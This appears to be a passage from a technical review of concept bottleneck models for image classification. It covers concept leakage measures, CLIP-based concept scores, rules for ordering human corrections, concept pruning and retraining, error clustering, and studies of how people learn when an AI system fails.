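*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer? (2025)* points out that leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly affect a model's performance. It proposes testing for leakage by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones. If the classifier trained on predicted concepts performs better, those concepts must contain information that the true ones lack.

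Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) define the surplus in terms of information theory. For one concept, the formula, as *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives it, is

CTLᵢ = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y))

Here ĉᵢ is the predicted value of the concept, cᵢ is the true value and y is the class. H(y) is the uncertainty about the class before any concept value is known, and I is how much a concept value reduces that uncertainty. With equal numbers of birds of species A and B, H(y) is 1 bit. The true value of "striped wing" is the same for both species, so it provides 0 bits of information about the class, while the predicted value identifies the species and so provides the full 1 bit. The concept-task leakage is therefore 1, the maximum. A related measure, inter-concept leakage, applies the same comparison to pairs of concepts.

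*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an average concept-task leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, from one training run each. A third type scored 0.002 because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore doesn't guarantee that the concepts explain the class.

Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025), in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn contributions themselves into a measure of leakage. They speak of leakage when irrelevant information supports a decision, and call their metric Irrelevant Concept Contribution. A simple ratio illustrates the idea, though their metric may weight things differently:

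irrelevant share = Σ |Rᵢ| over irrelevant concepts / Σ |Rᵢ| over all concepts

In the five-concept example, the relevances were 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, −0.5 and 0, so their absolute values add up to 5.0. If a field guide showed that a black throat has nothing to do with class A, that concept's relevance of 1.0 would make the irrelevant share 1.0 / 5.0, or 20%. Schoen and colleagues used their metric to compare bottleneck designs, training strategies and ways of reaching a decision. They found that models can match the best accuracy on commonly used datasets using only relevant concepts that contribute positively.

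This kind of check finds concepts that should not be in the explanation. It would miss the code of 0.95 and 0.75, because a striped wing is a relevant feature of species A. Comparing predicted concept values with true ones would reveal the code, but this requires true labels, which many recent models do not have.

Restricting the information available to the encoder reduces the surplus considerably. Saralajew and colleagues first measured how well the true instance-level concepts predict the species, and the best result was 37.5%. They then trained encoders on class-level concept labels alone and fitted a linear classifier to the resulting concept values.

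| Encoder's view of the picture | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept values |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.8% | 72% |
| Patches of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| Patches of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| Patches of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

With patches of 33 pixels, the concept values carried about as much information on the species as the true concepts did. Training the same encoder jointly raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. The true labels are noisy, so 37.5% is only a rough reference point, and some of the extra information in the whole-image model may be real visual detail that a yes-or-no label cannot express. Small patches also did not stop the encoder from using the head to predict concepts about other parts.

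*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that the evidence that leakage makes models less interpretable is often inconclusive, and that removing leakage is impractical under common real-world constraints, such as an incomplete list of concepts. The example with two striped species supports this argument, because the model could not tell them apart without leakage. The argument is weaker for contribution scores. A model may need information that is missing from its list of concepts, but a score that attributes this information to "striped wing" gives the user a false reason for the classification. Adding the missing concept to the list would give the model the information without mislabeling it.

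### Concepts from vision-language models

Many recent models avoid the need for concept labels by using CLIP, a network that turns images and texts into vectors and scores how well they match. The value for the concept "tail" is then the score for how well the photograph matches the word. In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this score depends on the part being visible. They compared images of a class with the part in view, images of the same class with the part out of view, and images of another class that lacks the part. Besides bird images, they used ImageNet and MonumAI, a collection of monument photographs.

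| Dataset | Part visible | Same class, part not visible | Other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |

The scores depend on the class and hardly at all on whether the part is visible. On CUB, images without the part had the higher average score in half of the comparisons, though these images include more close-ups, which tend to raise the score. Still, a contribution is the concept's weight times its value, so a tail outside the frame would get about the same contribution as one in full view. In tests cited by Saralajew and colleagues, concept values in label-free models likewise kept 87% to 90% of their size after the region named by the concept was deleted.

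As a remedy, Kazmierczak and colleagues propose CHILI, which splits CLIP's score into contributions from its internal components at each patch of the image. It gives more weight to components whose activity overlaps with hand-drawn outlines of the concepts, and discards the rest as context. They measured detection by the AUC, the chance that an image with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. CHILI raised the AUC from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet and from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB, a dataset of birds, where detection remained close to chance. Classification accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on every dataset.

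Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a more basic fault, which they call the linearity problem. In several popular designs, including the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues, a fixed network first turns the image into a list of features u. A linear layer W_c turns the features into concept values, and a second linear layer W_f turns those into class scores:

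s = W_f (W_c u) = (W_f W_c) u = W u

Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one. If the first layer preserves the information in the features, the second can undo the first, so the model can classify directly from the features, whatever the concepts are called.

Suppose a model computes a class score of 3u₁ + u₂ from two features, and an image has u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 2, for a score of 5. If "yellow underparts" equals u₁ and "striped wing" equals u₂, their weights are 3 and 1, and their shares of the score are 60% and 40%. If the concepts are instead "handle", equal to u₁ + u₂, and "fifth", equal to u₁ − u₂, then weights of 2 and 1 give the same class score for every possible image. For this image, "handle" contributes 6 and "fifth" contributes −1, or 120% and −20%. Conservation holds in both versions because the contributions add up to the class score, so checking it can't reveal that the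 second explanation is nonsense.

The words "handle" and "fifth" come from experiments by Tapli and colleagues, who replaced sensible concepts with vocabulary from a Wikipedia article on Roman law, and also with random strings of letters. Linear models still reached accuracies above 85% on a version of ImageNet with 100 classes. The team recommends such comparisons as standard practice. They are a useful first test for anyone who wants to rely on contribution scores, because if a model does equally well with random strings, its accuracy does not depend on what its concept names mean.

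Their remedy is to put a ReLU between two linear layers in the concept encoder, so that the layers no longer collapse into one. Irrelevant concepts then lowered accuracy on the 100 classes by roughly 25 percentage points, so the choice of concepts now matters. But accuracy with irrelevant concepts was still around 60%, when guessing would give 1%. The ReLU therefore reduces the problem but doesn't ensure that each value measures what its name describes.

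The ReLU also lowers accuracy somewhat when the concepts are sensible. To recover accuracy, Tapli and colleagues train the class predictor to imitate a classifier that uses the image features directly. This raised accuracy from 82.27% to 85.47%, compared with 91.30% for the direct classifier. They caution that models trained this way still need checking for leakage, which is reasonable because the direct classifier can use image information that the concepts leave out.

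They also propose a check to run before training. For each image, it measures how evenly a vision-language model's response is spread over the 100 concepts that match best. A perfectly even spread gives an entropy of 4.61, and lower values mean that a few concepts stand out. On the 100 ImageNet classes, sensible concepts scored 3.66, Roman law terms 4.50 and random strings 4.57. The gap was much smaller on CUB, where even the correct vocabulary, the annotated bird attributes, scored 4.31, compared with 4.49 for Roman law terms.

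## Using the scores to correct, prune and debug a model

A user still has to decide how to use a contribution score, even when the score is accurate and its concept is well named. People who build or use concept bottleneck models correct, prune and debug them, and such a score seems useful for all three tasks.

| Task | Input | Step | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a concept to check | The concept values for one image | Rank the concepts and have a person check the first few | A corrected prediction |
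| Removing a concept for good | The concepts the model uses for a class | A person marks those that should not count | An edited model |
| Finding groups of errors | Many misclassified images | Group the images that go wrong in the same way | Groups, each with the concepts behind it |

### Choosing which concept to check

Every check takes an expert's time, and a bird photograph has 112 concepts. Furby and colleagues suggested that contribution scores could show users which concepts to intervene on, but did not test this. The closest test is in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, where Shin, Jo and colleagues compared several rules for ordering the concepts. One rule ranks them by contribution:

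priorityᵢ = Σⱼ |cᵢ × ∂sⱼ/∂cᵢ|

Here cᵢ is the value of concept i, sⱼ is the score of class j, and the sum runs over all classes. Each term is the absolute value of gradient × input. With a linear class predictor and concept values between 0 and 1, the total equals the concept's value times the sum of its absolute weights. Furby and colleagues' percentages, by contrast, cover only the predicted class.

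The simplest rival is a random order. The uncertainty rule starts with the concept whose value is closest to 0.5. The expected-change rule sets a concept to 0 and then to 1, and computes the class probabilities each time. Its priority is

(1 − cᵢ) × D₀ + cᵢ × D₁

where D₀ and D₁ measure how far the new class probabilities are from the original ones (the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The rule treats cᵢ as the probability that the concept is present, so a large change counts for little if it would follow only from an unlikely answer.

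As in Koh and colleagues' experiments, the corrections came from recorded labels, not from an expert. On the birds, halving the species error took 43 corrections in random order and 12 with the uncertainty rule. After 20 corrections, the error fell by less than 4 percentage points with random order and by more than 16 with the uncertainty rule. On SkinCon, a set of skin disease photographs, the expected-change rule did best, though its lead over random order was smaller.

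The contribution rule also beat random order on the bird data when each correction covered a single concept, but not when each covered a whole group, such as all the wing colours. With group corrections, random order halved the error after correcting 11 of the 28 groups, and the uncertainty rule did so after 7. In synthetic data, the contribution rule worked less well as the share of concepts present approached one half, because many concepts then had similar contributions.

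### Why a large contributor can be a poor choice

The example with classes A and B shows what goes wrong. Suppose the encoder is now unsure about the striped wing and gives the five concepts the values in the table. Class A leads by 0.71, which gives it a probability of 67%.

| Concept | Value | Contribution rule | Distance from 0.5 | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow underparts | 0.99 | 3.96 | 0.49 | 0 |
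| Striped wing | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| Black throat | 0.95 | 2.09 | 0.45 | 0.0002 |
| Small size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Blue crown | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0 |

A person following the contribution rule would check the yellow underparts first and the striped wing fourth. Checking the underparts is pointless here because they add the same amount to both classes. Using a contrastive score would avoid that mistake, but it still wouldn't account for the encoder's confidence.

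If the encoder's value for the striped wing rises from 0.60 to 0.99, the contribution rule raises the wing's priority from 0.90 to 1.49, but its expected change falls from 0.060 to less than 0.003. The wing matters as much to the choice of class as before, but a check would now almost certainly confirm the encoder's prediction. The contribution rule also tends to overlook features that the encoder has missed. If the encoder gives a bird's blue crown a value of 0.02, the crown ranks last, although correcting that value could matter in a model with more classes.

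*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) bases its selection method on the same reasoning. The score for a concept adds its uncertainty to its influence on the predicted class and subtracts the cost of asking about it. Costs can differ a great deal because almost anyone can spot a fracture or a support device on a chest X-ray, while other findings need a radiologist. The researchers tune each part's weight on held-out data. With five questions per image, their method gained 5–10% in accuracy over competing methods on birds, chest X-rays and knee X-rays.

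The contribution rule takes less computation than the expected-change rule, but the time saved is trivial. For 112 concepts, the expected-change rule runs the class predictor 226 times, and Shin and colleagues timed one run at about 0.03 milliseconds. That comes to about 7 milliseconds per photograph, while a person takes roughly 0.7 seconds to label one concept. Choosing a concept to check therefore requires a calculation for each image, but it need not be a contribution score.

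Both better rules assume that a confident encoder is usually right. Chauhan and colleagues recalibrate the concept probabilities for this reason, and Shin and colleagues found that the uncertainty rule did worse than others on very noisy data, where the encoder was often wrong. An encoder that identifies a bird by its head and predicts the other concepts from that can be confidently wrong about the wing, and neither rule would select the wing concepts for a person to check.

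### Newer ways of choosing

*Measuring What Matters* selects the concepts whose correction is most likely to change the prediction. One of its test tasks is deciding whether a filled-in Sudoku board is valid. The concepts are 27 rules, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid only if it satisfies all of them. Suppose a class predictor weighs the rules equally, and the encoder gives 26 of them values near 1 but gives the fifth row 0.55. The fifth row then contributes least, so the contribution rule ranks it last for checking, although it is the only one worth checking.

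The same paper measures the work saved as the share of cases the model settles by itself minus the average share of concepts that people check. If checking an average of two of the 27 rules per board raises the share of cases settled from 20% to 40%, the work saved rises from 20% to 32.6%. Checking all 27 rules would take more work than it saved.

*Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) tested a ranking closer to a contribution score. For each image, the method multiplies each concept's value by its weight for every class, takes absolute values, and ranks the concepts by how much the results vary between classes. It correctly ranks last a concept that adds the same amount to every class. But it does the same to a concept that adds 2 to one class and subtracts 2 from another, because the absolute values are equal.

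Their alternative uses a set of small decision trees to imitate the class predictor and recommends combinations of up to three concepts. On the birds, the trees found much more useful concepts than the weight-based ranking. On news articles and restaurant reviews, the weight-based ranking did worse than random order, but that result comes from a small set of misclassified texts, which three doctoral students labelled by hand.

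In one of these texts, a diner praises the food and service but wishes the music were quieter. The diner gave four stars and the model predicted five, partly because it put too much weight on "customer expectations", which the review never mentions. Only the tree-based ranking led to a correction.

Using the same order of concepts for every image takes less work. In *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) fix the order before training by repeatedly adding the concept that is most informative about the class and overlaps least with those already chosen. For example, "red chest" would add almost nothing after "red breast", so a beak shape comes next. Ranking concepts by contribution doesn't account for this overlap, so several checks can cover the same evidence.

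Chen and colleagues prove that the expected number of checks can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of concepts, but only if the need for further checks falls quickly from one level of the list to the next. If each level doubles the number of concepts, that need must at least halve each time. Their fitted factor on the birds is 0.9636. If this is a factor per level, their theorem implies that the number of checks grows almost in proportion to the number of concepts.

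Older rules for ordering corrections remain common. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares only random order and the uncertainty rule. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes importance scores as the conventional way to order corrections. It instead ranks concepts by the gain from correcting each one, and looks for the smallest set of changes that flips the prediction.

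### When checking a concept makes the prediction worse

The large gains on the birds depend on class-level annotation. Correcting every concept reduced the species error to 0%, because the majority vote had given all birds of a species the same concept values. On SkinCon, where images of the same class differ in their concepts, the error was still about 29% after every concept was corrected. With sequential or joint training on SkinCon, corrections raised the error regardless of the order in which they were made.

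The recorded value may also differ from what a person would see. Most black terns in the bird data have black underparts, but some have white ones, which the majority vote records as black. A user who enters white, as the photograph shows, may push the model towards the wrong species. When Shin and colleagues trained and tested without the majority vote, correcting concepts in random order or in order of uncertainty did not reduce the error.

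Hidden body parts cause a similar problem. Researchers often set a concept to 0 if the relevant part is not visible. Shin and colleagues tried this on photographs for which the encoder had predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its starting level. A user who can't see a wing should not correct its concepts, however large their contributions are.

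### Removing a concept for good

Correcting a concept value fixes only one prediction. If a model has learned to recognise keyboards by the cats sitting on them, it will make the same mistake on other photographs, so it makes more sense to edit the class predictor.

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) tested such edits on models they built from existing image networks. They represented each concept by a direction in the network's internal features, measured how far an image lay along each direction, and trained a sparse linear layer on these measurements. To prune a concept, they set its weight for one class to zero.

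Pruning a large positive weight also lowers the class's score in general, so the model may choose that class too rarely. The researchers therefore also tried scaling up the remaining weights. If a class has positive weights of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 and a user prunes the first, multiplying the other two by 1.8 raises them to 2.7 and 1.8 and restores the total of 4.5.

In ten cases where the team knew which concept was misleading, pruning raised accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%, and pruning with rescaling raised it to 75.0%. Rescaling accounted for more than two thirds of that gain. Fine-tuning on images from the new setting gave an accuracy of 85.9%.

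In each of the user test's nine tasks, one class had a misleading cue in its training images but not in its test images. In one task, for example, every training image of a keyboard also contained a cat. Thirty volunteers, all machine-learning practitioners or researchers, saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to prune. They did not see the model's accuracy before or after their edits.

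| Edit | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Random pruning of as many concepts | 60.4% |
| Pruning by users | 71.9% |
| Greedy pruning | 74.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 82.4% |

At each step, greedy pruning removes the concept whose removal most improves test accuracy, so it needs labelled images from the new setting, as fine-tuning does. The users had none, but they achieved over 80% of the gain from greedy pruning and nearly half the gain from fine-tuning. On average, they pruned 3.65 concepts per task and took 34 seconds. All 30 users improved the models on average across the nine tasks, but only eight improved every model. The comparison with random pruning shows that their choice of concepts mattered. The accuracies cover only the affected class, so they don't show whether the edits harmed other classes.

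This use requires only the class weights, not per-image scores, but contributions averaged over many images might produce a better list. In this design, doubling the length of a concept's direction halves its values, so the weight must double to have the same effect. A ranking by weight can therefore depend on an arbitrary scale, which cancels out when weight is multiplied by value. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not compare the two rankings.

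### Retraining after removal

Pruning a concept does not always help. In the post-hoc design, a linear layer follows a linear measurement of the image, so the remaining concepts can carry much of the same information. A model that relied heavily on the pruned concept may also have learned little else.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) addresses both problems with a method called CBDebug. A person first marks the concepts that should not affect the classification. The method then records how strongly each marked concept is active in every training image and uses these values to find images that show the usual, misleading association between the concept and the class.

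To do this, it makes a copy of the training data with the class labels shuffled, which breaks any link between the labels and the marked concepts. A classifier learns to distinguish shuffled from real pairs. If η is its estimated probability that a pair is shuffled, the image gets the weight

u = η / (1 − η)

A waterbird on a beach is a typical real pair, so η might be 0.2 and its weight 0.25. A waterbird on grass looks more like a shuffled pair, so η might be 0.8 and its weight 4. The method also alters many low-weight images by mixing in one of the marked concepts, chosen at random, while keeping the label. For example, it might blend an image of a waterbird on water with a picture of bamboo. It then retrains the model on the weighted and altered images.

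Six computer science graduate students marked concepts for the post-hoc design and for PIP-Net, a model that uses typical image patches as its concepts instead of words. The table gives the accuracy for the worst group of images, such as waterbirds on land.

| Method | PIP-Net, waterbirds | PIP-Net, cats and dogs | Post-hoc, waterbirds | Post-hoc, cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
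| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removal alone made the post-hoc models worse, which seems to contradict the test with 30 users. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that these models use only about 10 to 30 concepts and had relied on the background instead of useful concepts. The lack of rescaling may also have contributed, since they describe removal simply as setting weights to zero. The results varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of about 16 points for both removal and CBDebug when applied to the post-hoc models on waterbirds.

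A shortcut can return after ordinary retraining. Before the edits, the post-hoc model's top concepts for "waterbird" included "sea", "harbor" and "lake". After concept removal and ordinary retraining, they included "beach" and "water". After CBDebug, all five top concepts described the bird.

The team also used GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI language model, instead of the students to judge from each concept's name whether it was misleading. In the post-hoc models, worst-group accuracy rose from 25.8% to 58.3% on the waterbirds and from 84.5% to 87.5% on the cats and dogs. On face photographs, it rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. For skin lesions, the AUC rose from 0.393 to 0.580, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. Removal without retraining was again unreliable and left accuracy for the worst waterbird group at 2.5%.

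CBDebug doesn't need contribution scores or the size of the class weights. The students saw the full list of concepts that the post-hoc model used and judged them by name. Two students working on the same model agreed on only about half of these concepts, so a ranking might have helped them focus on the ones that mattered most. The retraining step uses each image's concept values, but not the contributions of those concepts.

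### Finding groups of errors

Both kinds of pruning depend on someone recognising a misleading concept on sight. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, start instead from the model's mistakes and look for groups of images that it gets wrong for the same reason.

They first collect the misclassified images from a validation set. For each image and concept, they calculate the expected-change score that Shin and colleagues proposed for choosing corrections. They average these scores over the images of each true class and keep the highest-scoring concepts. They then cluster the images by the encoder's raw outputs for those concepts, with extra training terms that favour clusters whose members share the same true and predicted concept values. To explain a cluster, they change one concept at a time and measure how much an image's probability of belonging to the cluster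 changes. The concepts with the largest effects become the cluster's keywords.

The team tested CB-SLICE on data with known problem groups, such as landbirds photographed over water. Precision is the share of known-group members among the ten images most typical of the matching cluster, and purity is their share in the whole cluster. The table compares CB-SLICE with the best result from any competing method on the same jointly trained models.

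| Data | Precision, CB-SLICE | Precision, best rival | Purity, CB-SLICE | Purity, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Faces | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Sums of two digits | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.56 |

Sequentially trained models gave similar results, except that another method matched CB-SLICE's precision on cats and dogs. Part of CB-SLICE's advantage probably comes from clustering only the misclassified images.

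The keywords can also show whether an error comes from the encoder or the class predictor. In one cluster, the model misclassified landbirds as waterbirds because the encoder wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds, and close to 100% of those pictured with a lake in the background are. The background alone does not explain the mistake, since the model classifies about 80% of landbirds over water correctly. This kind of error calls for better concept predictions. In other clusters, the encoder gets every keyword right but the class predictor still fails. This happens with blond men without a big nose, who make up only about 1.5% of the men in the face data. Errors of this kind call for more training examples of the rare combination.

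CB-SLICE changes concept values and reruns the class predictor, rather than using contribution scores or a ranking of class weights. Like the rules for choosing corrections, its first step can miss a concept that the encoder predicts wrongly but with near certainty. Such a concept can have a low expected-change score, even though the validation labels would reveal the mistake. The method also depends on the list of concepts, which in these tests included the attributes behind the known problem groups, such as the background of a bird photograph. Konforti and colleagues caution that the method may work less well if the concept labels are noisy or the list is incomplete.

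## How a ranked list of concepts could help a person foresee errors

Developers can prune or retrain a model, but a birdwatcher or a radiologist usually has to take it as it is and decide, for each image, whether to accept its answer. Furby and colleagues had such domain experts in mind when they wrote that contribution scores should improve a person's mental model of the error boundary. They did not explain how, but their claim seems to depend on four steps.

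| What the person does | What this requires |
|---|---|
| Reads the concepts with the largest shares | A short list, and shares that reflect what the class depended on |
| Compares them with the photograph | Concepts that people can recognise, on body parts that are in view |
| Notices faults that recur | Many cases, and news of which predictions were wrong |
| Overrules the model when such a fault appears | A fault that is common in wrong predictions and rare in right ones |

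A birdwatcher who never learns the true species can see when the list doesn't match the bird, but can't find out which mismatches go with wrong answers. Even with feedback, learning takes time. Furby later found that people needed several interactions with a model to understand how it reached decisions.

A fault can also be a poor reason to overrule the model even if it is much more common among wrong predictions than right ones. Suppose a model is right on 775 of 1,000 photographs, about the rate of the independent bird model, and a certain fault appears in 60% of its wrong predictions and 20% of its right ones. The user will see the fault in 135 wrong predictions and 155 right ones. Overruling all 290 would help only if the user could name the species correctly in more than 155 of them.

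### Learning when Marvin fails

Bansal and colleagues used a game to test how well people learn an error boundary. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 25 in each condition, saw objects of various shapes, colours and sizes on an assembly line and had to say whether each was defective. An AI system called Marvin recommended an answer. Workers could accept it or press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, so it paid only when Marvin's chance of being right was above 80%. The team had chosen at random which objects counted as defective, so workers could make money only by learning when Marvin failed.

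In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle and nothing else. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. This worker made most of their wrong decisions before round 45 and eventually worked out that colour didn't matter. On average, workers came closer to the best possible play as the game went on. They earned less when Marvin failed on two kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on one. They also generally earned less when more features were visible.

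It also mattered how consistently Marvin's errors followed the pattern. When Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and on no other objects, the share of workers who made the better choice still rose over time and eventually reached 100%. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and also on 15% of the rest, that share stayed close to 50%.

The payments may explain part of this difference. When Marvin was wrong 15% of the time outside the pattern, accepting its answer there earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it was never wrong there, so a cautious worker who had understood the pattern might still have pressed "compute". The team also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, which probably makes learning look easier than it is.

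Other evidence also suggests that people benefit from knowing when a system fails. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study of simulated battles in which researchers made AI systems fail in specific situations, such as when an enemy stood in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants with better mental models of the AI made better choices about when to use it. Those who understood this failure rule could also draw the enemy out of that quadrant before using the AI. The evidence is still narrow. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

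A list of concepts could make a model's error boundary easier to learn. Bansal and colleagues point out that errors can look random to a person who sees different features from those the model uses. For example, a birdwatcher might see no reason why a model fails on some gulls and not others. If "yellow wing" appears in the list whenever the model fails, the birdwatcher could find a simple rule for the failures.

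But bird photographs are much harder than the game. There are 112 concepts instead of a few features, and mismatches between list and bird also occur when the model is right. Saralajew and colleagues measured 82% agreement between class-level and instance-level labels, so a person who saw what the annotators saw would disagree with a perfect class-level encoder on about 20 concepts in the average photograph, even if the model named every species correctly. This resembles the version of the game in which Marvin failed both inside and outside the pattern.

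### Four errors on a bird photograph

Whether a list helps also depends on what went wrong. An error is easiest to notice when a leading concept is one the bird plainly lacks. In the tests by Furby and colleagues, the jointly trained model with a sigmoid classified a herring gull as a Nashville warbler, a small grey and yellow songbird. These are the five concepts with the largest shares.

| Concept | Value | Relevance | Rank by relevance | Share |
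|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow wing | 0.26 | 0.037 | 11th | 7.5% |
| Multi-coloured back | 0.37 | 0.050 | 9th | 7.2% |
| Yellow upperparts | 0.41 | 0.053 | 8th | 7.0% |
| Grey crown | 0.94 | 0.099 | 1st | 5.7% |
| Grey nape | 0.89 | 0.093 | 2nd | 5.7% |

Anyone who sees "yellow wing" at the top of the list for a gull will suspect a mistake, but the list reveals the mistake partly by accident. The model predicts that the top three concepts are absent, and they come first only because the formula divides each concept's relevance by its value. Seven yellow features together have 40% of the shares but less than a fifth of the relevance.

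In the ranking by relevance, the first seven concepts all describe grey colouring: grey crown, nape, upperparts, primary colour, back, forehead and wing. An adult herring gull has a white head, so a grey crown is also wrong, but a user is more likely to accept it. So the relevance ranking, which describes this prediction better, would make the error harder to see.

A second kind of error occurs when the encoder identifies the concepts correctly but the class predictor weighs them badly. If "black eyes" had the largest share in a prediction of "oriole", a birdwatcher would know that this was weak evidence. But a linear class predictor uses the same weights for every photograph, so "black eyes" would also rank high when the prediction was correct. The user would learn that the model identifies orioles in an odd way, but not which of its oriole predictions are wrong.

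The list for the predicted class also can't show that a concept has too little weight for the true class. Oikarinen and colleagues' ImageNet model made such an error when it classified a picture of a hamper as a shopping basket. Its most active concepts, including "a basket" and "made of rope or string", fit the picture. The team compared the two objects and learned that hampers are more often woven, so they raised the weight of "made of rope or string" for "hamper" and lowered it for "shopping basket". They made five edits of this kind, which corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 others wrong. Finding the fault took knowledge of both classes, which the list for "shopping basket" alone doesn't provide.

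The encoder can also miss the concept that should have decided the class. Suppose the five-concept example includes another species, D, with the same weights as A except that a striped wing has a weight of 1.3 instead of 1.5 and a blue crown has 1.0 instead of −2.0. A bird of species D has all five features. If the encoder detects them all, D scores 4.8 and A scores 2.0. If it gives the blue crown a value of 0, D scores 3.8 and the model predicts A, which scores 4.0.

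The list for A then gives the blue crown 0% and is identical to the list for a real bird of species A. Users could not learn to tell the two cases apart from these lists alone, however much they practiced, though someone who looked at the bird might wonder why its bright blue crown contributed nothing. A contrastive score between A and D doesn't help either, because the crown's value is 0, so its contribution is also 0.

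In a similar case from the published tables, the independent model classified a hooded merganser as a red-breasted merganser. A birdwatcher might check the bill first, because it is black in a male hooded merganser and red in a red-breasted merganser. The model gave "black bill" a value of 0.4992, just below the 0.5 that counts as present. The concept has a share of 0.0%, although 43 other concepts have at least a small share. Since its value is far from 0, the software probably dropped negative weights, as it seems to have done elsewhere. If so, the list leaves out evidence against the class even when the encoder has partly detected it.

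A wrong class can also have a list that looks reasonable. The independent model classified the same herring gull as a California gull. Except for the black on the tail, the 24 concepts with the largest shares, such as white underparts, a grey back and medium size, would fit either species. Adult herring gulls have pale eyes, while adult California gulls have dark ones. The model gave "black eyes" a value of 0.98, but the concept ranks 47th, with a share of 0.09%, so hardly any user would read that far down the list. Leg colour would also help, but the only leg colours among the 112 concepts are grey, black and buff, not the pink of a herring gull or the yellowish green of a California gull.

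Oikarinen and colleagues treat the lack of a suitable concept as a separate type of error, and give the example of a barn spider that their model classified as a European garden spider. A ranking cannot reveal which concepts are missing from the list. A direct warning that the model often confuses similar gulls would be more useful. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes such warnings. Developers would test how a system performs on different groups of cases and describe the results to users. They could start with the groups of errors that CB-SLICE finds. Users would not have to discover the error patterns themselves, but they would depend on developers having found them.

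### How much of the list to show

The Baltimore oriole classification is divided among 38 concepts, none with a share above 7%. Showing all of them gives the user a lot to read, but any cut-off omits some. The table shows the effect of several cut-offs on the independent model's list.

| Rule | Concepts shown | Total share |
|---|---|---|
| The top three | 3 | 20% |
| Every concept with at least 5% | 5 | 32% |
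| Enough concepts to reach 50% | 9 | 51% |
| Enough concepts to reach 80% | 17 | 83% |
| Every concept with at least 1% | 22 | 94% |

Removing every concept below a minimum share is risky when many concepts describe the same thing. The 5% rule removes all nine concepts for black plumage, though the black throat misses the cut-off by only 0.005 percentage points. Grouping the nine before applying the cut-off would put black plumage at the top of the list.

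A sparse class predictor, which has few nonzero weights, shortens the list without hiding anything that the class score used. In the ImageNet model that Oikarinen and colleagues built, the top five concepts often explain 60–70% of a decision. In a dense version, the top five explain only a few percent, and the rest is spread over thousands of other concepts. Sparsity lowered accuracy from 74.09% to 71.95% on ImageNet and from 48.25% to 43.68% on a set of scene photographs, but made almost no difference on the bird photographs.

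People may not notice the advantage unless the display shows how much of the decision the listed concepts cover. The team asked crowdworkers to compare explanations from the sparse and dense versions, each a list of five concept names without numbers, and sparsity had little effect on the ratings. They suspect that the two versions often had similar top five names and that the task didn't account for how much of the decision those names covered. A line such as "all other concepts: 35%" would supply that information. The comparison used only images that the models had classified correctly, so it doesn't show whether a sparse list helps people spot errors.

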